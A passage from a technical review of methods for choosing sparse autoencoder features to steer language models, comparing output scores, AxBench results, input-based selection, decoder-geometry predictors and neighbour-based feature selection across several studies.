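*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free text, reuses all four FADE measures. Like FADE, it compares the best steering setting to a baseline with the feature switched off, so chance can inflate its faithfulness scores in the same way.

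Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, also tests descriptions on both the input and output sides. Its output score uses changes in logits rather than generated text, which avoids some of the noise in short samples. It also penalises descriptions that confuse promotion with suppression, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test doesn't reliably do.

However, DAFI's score depends on whether individual tokens fit the description, so it can't distinguish a description that only identifies the promoted words from one that also explains how the feature changes a longer text. A description that names "war" and "battle" could pass whether the model goes on to write about armies or about companies competing for customers.

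## Choosing features to steer by their effect on output

People who want to steer a model toward a concept usually choose a feature by its label or by how strongly it responds to text about that concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that features chosen this way often steer badly. They propose first measuring each feature's effect on the output, then discarding features that have little effect on the tokens they are supposed to promote.

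### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues define two scores, and both start from a list of the feature's 20 most promoted tokens.

The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. It uses up to 100 passages from Neuronpedia for each feature, and takes from each passage the token that activates the feature most. The score is the share of these tokens that are also on the list. If the top token is on the list for 41 of 50 passages, the input score is 0.82.

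The output score measures how likely the model is to say a listed token when someone amplifies the feature. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,".
2. Find the largest activation of any feature in the SAE, add ten times that value to the activation of the feature under test, and run the model again.
3. Find the listed token that the model now ranks highest as the next token.
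4. Calculate (1 − r/V) · p, where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. Then subtract the same quantity for the normal run.

The rank factor, 1 − r/V, makes almost no difference. It lowers the score by r·p/V. A token at rank r can't have a probability p above 1/r, because every token ahead of it is at least as likely, so the reduction is never more than 1/V. For Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, that is about four millionths.

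We can therefore read the output score as the probability of the most likely listed token under strong steering, minus the probability of such a token without steering. The subtraction rarely matters, because most listed tokens are very unlikely to follow "In my experience," without steering. Arad and colleagues point out that the steered run alone is usually enough.

A feature can have a low output score even if steering with it works perfectly. For example, a feature that made the model choose evenly among a thousand "-ing" verbs would give each verb a probability of 0.001, so its output score would be about 0.001. Liu and Deng's entropy criterion has the same weakness.

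### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the early layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the middle layers, both scores were low. In the last third of each model, the early-layer pattern reversed.

The high input scores probably depend on Gemma's tied embeddings. One feature in layer 1 activates on "cleared" and "clearing", which are also among its most promoted tokens, giving it an input score of 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings are untied, a similar feature would probably score near zero. The output scores in early layers could also be low partly because steering adds too little. The amount added depends on the activations at the feature's own layer, and the vectors that later layers add may be much larger.

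Few features scored high on both measures. Arad and colleagues conclude that most features are either "input features" or "output features", but the definitions make this result likely. A feature scores high on both only if it responds to the same small group of tokens that it promotes as the next word, and text rarely repeats a word immediately. A feature can have clear inputs and clear outputs without this overlap. The "Max" feature, for example, promotes "imus" and "imize" rather than "Max", so its input score is probably low.

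### What steering with each kind of feature produces

Feature 9508, from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, has forms of "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, with an occasional "primary school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

So the feature affects the output, but not in the way one would predict from its promoted tokens. At medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a teacher who was responsible for teaching someone's son. Arad and colleagues count this as no effect, and a single text could be a coincidence, but it fits the same pattern. Someone who wanted text about primary education might find this feature useful. TokenChange, which includes the response of later layers, would probably have listed "school".

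A low output score can therefore mean either that the feature has little effect or that it has an effect its logit weights don't show. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases because it covers only the listed tokens.

Steering with feature 8827, from layer 22, has the effect one would expect from the tokens it promotes, which are forms of "hair". Its output score is 0.81 and its input score is 0. At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it repeated "hair" until the end of the text. Another feature with a high output score promotes "crime", "corruption" and "violence", and steering with it produced a sentence about committing murder.

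The few features that score high on both measures tend to produce companion words, which often occur next to the token at the top of the list:

| Top of the list | Word that appears in the steered text | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| have | been | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| entered | into | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| long | term | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| contact | lenses | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| missions | statement | 0.87 | 0.30 |

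The companion words appear lower on the lists. "Lenses" is 18th on the list for the "contact" feature, after many forms of "contact" in several languages. The feature's high output score probably comes from "lenses", since the calculation uses whichever listed token becomes most likely. If the list had ten tokens instead of 20, the feature might have scored close to zero. Someone who steered with this feature to make the model write about contacting people would get text about lenses.

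Arad and colleagues checked this pattern using pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Features with high input scores produced words strongly associated with the top of their list, whatever their output score. For features with only a high output score, the average pointwise mutual information was negative, probably because these features produce the top token itself, and a word rarely follows itself in ordinary text. The comparison used only 100 to 200 word pairs per model.

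They suggest that mixed features may be less suitable for steering. Their filter doesn't remove them, however, because it uses only the output score.

### Does filtering improve steering?

To test whether the output score predicts how well a feature steers, Arad and colleagues steered with every sampled feature on 50 short openings and let the model write up to 20 tokens after each. They counted how many of the feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in each text and called the average "generation success". For each feature, they tried 12 strengths and kept the one with the best balance between generation success and perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to Gemma-2-9B. They excluded strengths that produced more than three listed tokens per text on average, because those texts tended to be incoherent.

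The average success was about 0.5 to 0.6 without a filter. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. A much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference.

Some of this gain comes from leaving out early layers. In the later layers alone, the average success was already about 0.8 before any filtering, so picking late features would achieve that much without the output score. Filtering by output score raises the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

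The measure is also partly circular. The output score is high when steering makes a listed token likely, and generation success counts the same listed tokens in steered text. The opening used to compute the score, "In my experience,", is also one of the 50 used to measure generation success. The experiment still shows that one forward pass at an extreme strength predicts results on other openings at more moderate strengths, which isn't guaranteed. It doesn't show that the text is about the concept a person had in mind, or that the feature is better for steering than one with a different kind of effect.

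### The AxBench results

AxBench is a more independent check. Wu, Arora and colleagues published this benchmark in 2025 and found that simple methods steered better than SAE features. It pairs each SAE feature with a concept, taken from the label that Neuronpedia had already published for the feature. The model answers ordinary instructions while someone steers it towards the concept, and a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept, whether it is fluent, and whether it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

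3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a feature can't score well by making the model repeat one word.

Arad and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The table shows their results at each threshold, followed by the scores AxBench had published for other methods.

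| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, as published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
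| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

(The difference in means is a steering vector that points from the average activation on one kind of text to the average on another. ReFT-r1 and LoReFT learn how to change the activations from examples, and LoRA trains a small set of extra weights.)

In Arad and colleagues' own runs, adding the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. They describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's published scores for SAEs, which are 2.9 and 3.4 times lower than their best scores. But their runs without the filter already scored well above the published figures. The smaller factors are the fairer measure of the filter's effect because everything else stays the same.

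Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they used different instructions or because language-model judges are unstable. The way they average the ratings could also contribute. According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), AxBench calculates the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test answers, and then take the harmonic mean. This can never give a lower score and can give a much higher one. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 2 and 0, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives both answers 0, so the overall score is 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and an overall score of 1.2.

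If the published scores for the other methods follow AxBench's procedure, the comparison favours the SAE features. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is less affected, since Arad and colleagues calculated both scores the same way.

### Which concepts survive the filter

AxBench supplies one feature per concept, so the filter can only remove a concept from the average, not replace its feature with a better one. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remain at each threshold, so it is hard to judge how useful the filter is. If a quarter of the concepts at layer 20 passed the strictest threshold, and we counted the others as failures, the score would fall from 0.546 to about 0.14.

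The true share could be small. Layer 20 is about halfway through the model, where the depth profile suggests that high output scores are rare. The results there also fall from 0.373 to 0.338 when the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and then jump to 0.546. Averages over few concepts vary in this way. With 25 concepts and a standard deviation of 0.5 between them, the standard error would be 0.1.

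The published scores for the other methods come from AxBench's runs, and Arad and colleagues didn't recalculate them for the surviving concepts, which may be easier for every method. A feature with a high output score usually promotes a particular word, and getting a model to mention "hair" is probably easier than getting it to express a complicated idea. Similarly, Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting also scored higher on the labels they had selected than on random labels from Neuronpedia. They suspect that the model understands simpler labels better.

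The claim that filtered SAE features are competitive with supervised methods remains unproven. At layer 31, their best score is higher than ReFT-r1's and lower than LoRA's. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues report that their best score is 90.7% of the best comparable method's, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA at that layer, and the features' best score is 86.7% of ReFT-r1's. Prompting scores about twice as high as the filtered features at both layers. Running the other methods on only the concepts that survived filtering would settle how the SAE features compare.

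The number of features left after filtering matters less to someone who can choose freely among concepts, or who has several candidate features for one concept. They can score the candidates and steer with the highest-scoring one. This is probably the most practical use of the score, although Arad and colleagues didn't test it directly.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge sometimes gave the concept a 0 when the steering had clearly worked. When they steered with a feature they had labelled "spain", the model wrote a code sample with a comment in Spanish, but the judge didn't count this as including the concept. A "cavalry" feature made the model write about a horse when the instruction was about a chicken, and this also got a 0. Text-based labels can cause failures too, since a feature that reliably makes the model write about something other than its label gets no credit.

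### Tests on other SAEs and models

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and tested the output score on them. The SAEs covered five types, six levels of sparsity and three models, including Qwen-2.5-3B, which isn't a Gemma model. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a language model label them from text that activates them, and measured steering with AxBench's method. The table shows the average AxBench score for all the features and for two selections of them.

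| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by change in token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selecting by output score raised the average by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 in every model. The gain is close to what Arad and colleagues found at layer 20, and it is good evidence that the score is useful beyond the SAEs on which they developed it. All three of Wang and colleagues' SAE layers are near the middle of the model, so the gain doesn't come from leaving out early layers.

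The third column uses their own alternative, the change in token confidence. In the version they used, this is the change in −ln p from amplifying the feature, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying the feature raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, −ln p falls from 1.6 to 0.2, a change of −1.4. They select the features with the largest changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't need a list of promoted tokens, so it could detect a feature like "primary", whose effect doesn't match its list.

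It is less clear that the alternative steers better. Wang and colleagues formed several subsets of features, some with only one to five in each direction, tested them all for steering, and kept the best subset for each SAE. Choosing the best subset after testing raises its score by chance, especially when the subsets are small. The selection by output score had the same number of features but was not chosen from several subsets. Wang and colleagues also report an average advantage of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table give 41%, 37% and 13%. They may have averaged over individual SAEs, in which case a few with very low scores could have a large effect.

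They also found that SAEs with more interpretable features tended to be better for steering. Their interpretability score measures how well text descriptions of features predict the features' activations. Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between this score and steering performance was about 0.30, so the SAE with the higher score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for those with many active features.

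Wang and colleagues report that the correlation vanished (−0.07) after they selected features by token confidence. But this figure is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved steering, not how well the selected features steer. An SAE that starts with a low steering score has more room for a large percentage gain, so interpretable SAEs could still have the best features for steering after selection. The correlation is also measured across whole SAEs, so it doesn't show which feature to choose within one.

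### Choosing features by their inputs more carefully

Jørgensen and Hansen reached steering scores close to LoRA's with a method that depends mostly on when features activate. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users had tagged each post with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share was above a threshold. For each tag, they then looked for the feature whose predictions matched it best.

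Their score for a match is a version of the F1 score:

2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP is the number where it predicts the tag wrongly, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With the settings used, w is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so a wrong prediction counts about ten times as much as a missed post. The best matches are therefore features that are rarely active on other topics.

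They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum. On layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B-it, the matches from several forums had average AxBench scores similar to the published score for LoRA, but below the score for prompting. When steered with the "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking.

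Removing the output score from this procedure lowered the results only modestly. This does not necessarily contradict Arad and colleagues, because the procedure's threshold of 0.001 is lenient. In their AxBench runs, that threshold raised the score by 27% at layer 20 and 7% at layer 31, and most of the gain at layer 20 came from the much stricter threshold of 0.1. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about how well the stricter threshold would work.

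The matched features steered well without any output test. Jørgensen and Hansen compared them with random features, using Neuronpedia's labels for both groups, and the matched features still did better. This result is harder to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that the text that activates a feature does little to predict how well it steers. Their input score, however, only checks whether single activating tokens match the list of promoted tokens. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball represents a topic rather than the current word, and a topic affects which words come next. It seems that input-based selection can work well when it looks for topic features like this one.

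Differences in the steering procedure may also matter. Arad and colleagues replace the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, which loses everything the SAE failed to capture. Jørgensen and Hansen add the missing part back and change only the chosen feature. They also choose the steering strength separately for each feature, using 20 instructions per strength.

They couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the same procedure and the Llama Scope SAEs. The test covered the whole pipeline, so the problem could lie in the SAEs, the steering strengths or the matching rather than the output score. Still, the output score has not been tested successfully on a model with untied embeddings, since Qwen-2.5-3B ties its embeddings, as Gemma 2 does. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Gemma 2 and only residual-stream SAEs.

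### When selection uses activations alone

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) provides a clearer example of how activation-based selection can fail. Ten AI agents had to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, among 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B-it. The agents could write any text and see which features it activated, but they couldn't steer with a feature before choosing it.

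The best agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100 at separating text about the concept from similar text, close to the 98.9 scored by features that experts chose. The gap was much larger for steering, where the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8. Tan and colleagues measured steering by how much it increased the presence of the concept, compared with normal text and with steering in a random direction.

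Some of the expert features came from public steering presets, so someone had probably already found that they steer well. An automatic procedure also set the steering strength for the agents' features, while the experts' features kept a fixed strength. The gap may therefore overstate how much the agents lost by choosing features based on activation. Giving the agents an output score as well, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the gap the score closes.

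### Predicting steering from decoder geometry

All the output measures so far require at least one run of the model per feature. Arad and colleagues report six seconds per feature on one GPU, so scoring a dictionary of 16,384 features takes about 27 hours. A full steering test takes far longer per feature. Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours on two GPUs to test 100 features.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict steering from the decoder directions alone, without running the model. They measured crowding around a feature as the average cosine between its decoder direction and the 50 most similar directions in the SAE. Adding a multiple of one decoder direction to the stream also pushes it along every similar direction. If the neighbours have related effects, a crowded feature should need less steering than an isolated one.

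They tested this on a single behaviour, refusal. For each feature, they looked for the smallest steering coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points. In the Gemma and Llama models, features in crowded regions did tend to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.546 across 73 features. It was −0.288 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer and the measure of crowding. In Qwen3-8B, crowding was unrelated to coefficient size among the features that could reach the target.

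These correlations don't lead to useful predictions of the coefficient. When Khan and colleagues tested a regression on held-out features, it never explained more than 7% of the variance. They attribute this partly to having tried only nine coefficient values. Their key-phrase method for detecting refusals also missed more than 40% of the refusals in a check of 160 answers.

The result may depend on how Khan and colleagues chose the features. They started with features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. On average, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were more than three times as closely aligned with the selected features' average direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. Crowding may therefore help only when the surrounding features promote the same behaviour. For a different behaviour, neighbours could equally add unwanted effects, and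 Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work.

Their measure also concerns how large a coefficient a feature needs, not how well it steers. A feature that needs a large coefficient isn't necessarily worse, because a person can use one as long as the text stays coherent. The measure therefore isn't a direct alternative to the output score. They did screen their features with a test they describe as similar to Arad and colleagues', but it measures the total change in the next-token probabilities, regardless of which tokens change.

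### Adding neighbouring features

Similarity between decoder directions can also help choose a set of features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studies tasks such as making text less toxic, where the steering vector combines many features. The standard approach selects the features whose activations differ most between good and bad examples. But SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and this approach may miss some whose activations differ too little.

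Their method, NIFS, takes the highest-ranked features and adds the features with the most similar decoder directions, giving less weight to those that are less similar. It keeps the total number of features the same, so the neighbours replace lower-ranked features. They applied it to four existing selection methods on three tasks, using Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, with a median gain of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%. On Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 success rates rose, mostly by less than 2 percentage points.

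Neighbours seem to give a small but fairly consistent improvement. The experiments don't include the output score, and the initial ranking uses only activations. One could rank features by their effect on the output and then add neighbours, but NIFS doesn't test this.

The neighbours also show that text-based labels can be a poor guide to what features write to the residual stream. One selected feature has the Neuronpedia label "medical test results and their implications", and its closest neighbour has a label about punctuation marks that indicate pauses. The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.44, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The two features therefore share a substantial part of their direct effect, though their labels don't suggest it.

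### Correcting the steering vector

When a feature steers badly, one can measure the effects of steering and adjust the vector instead of discarding the feature. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy did this in 2024 with a method called SAE-TS. According to Liu, Wang and Zou, SAE-TS uses a linear approximation to reduce the side effects of steering with individual features.

This kind of correction could help when filtering can't, for example when a concept's only feature has a low output score. Unlike filtering, though, it produces a vector that differs from the feature's decoder direction, so the feature's logit weights no longer show which tokens the vector promotes.
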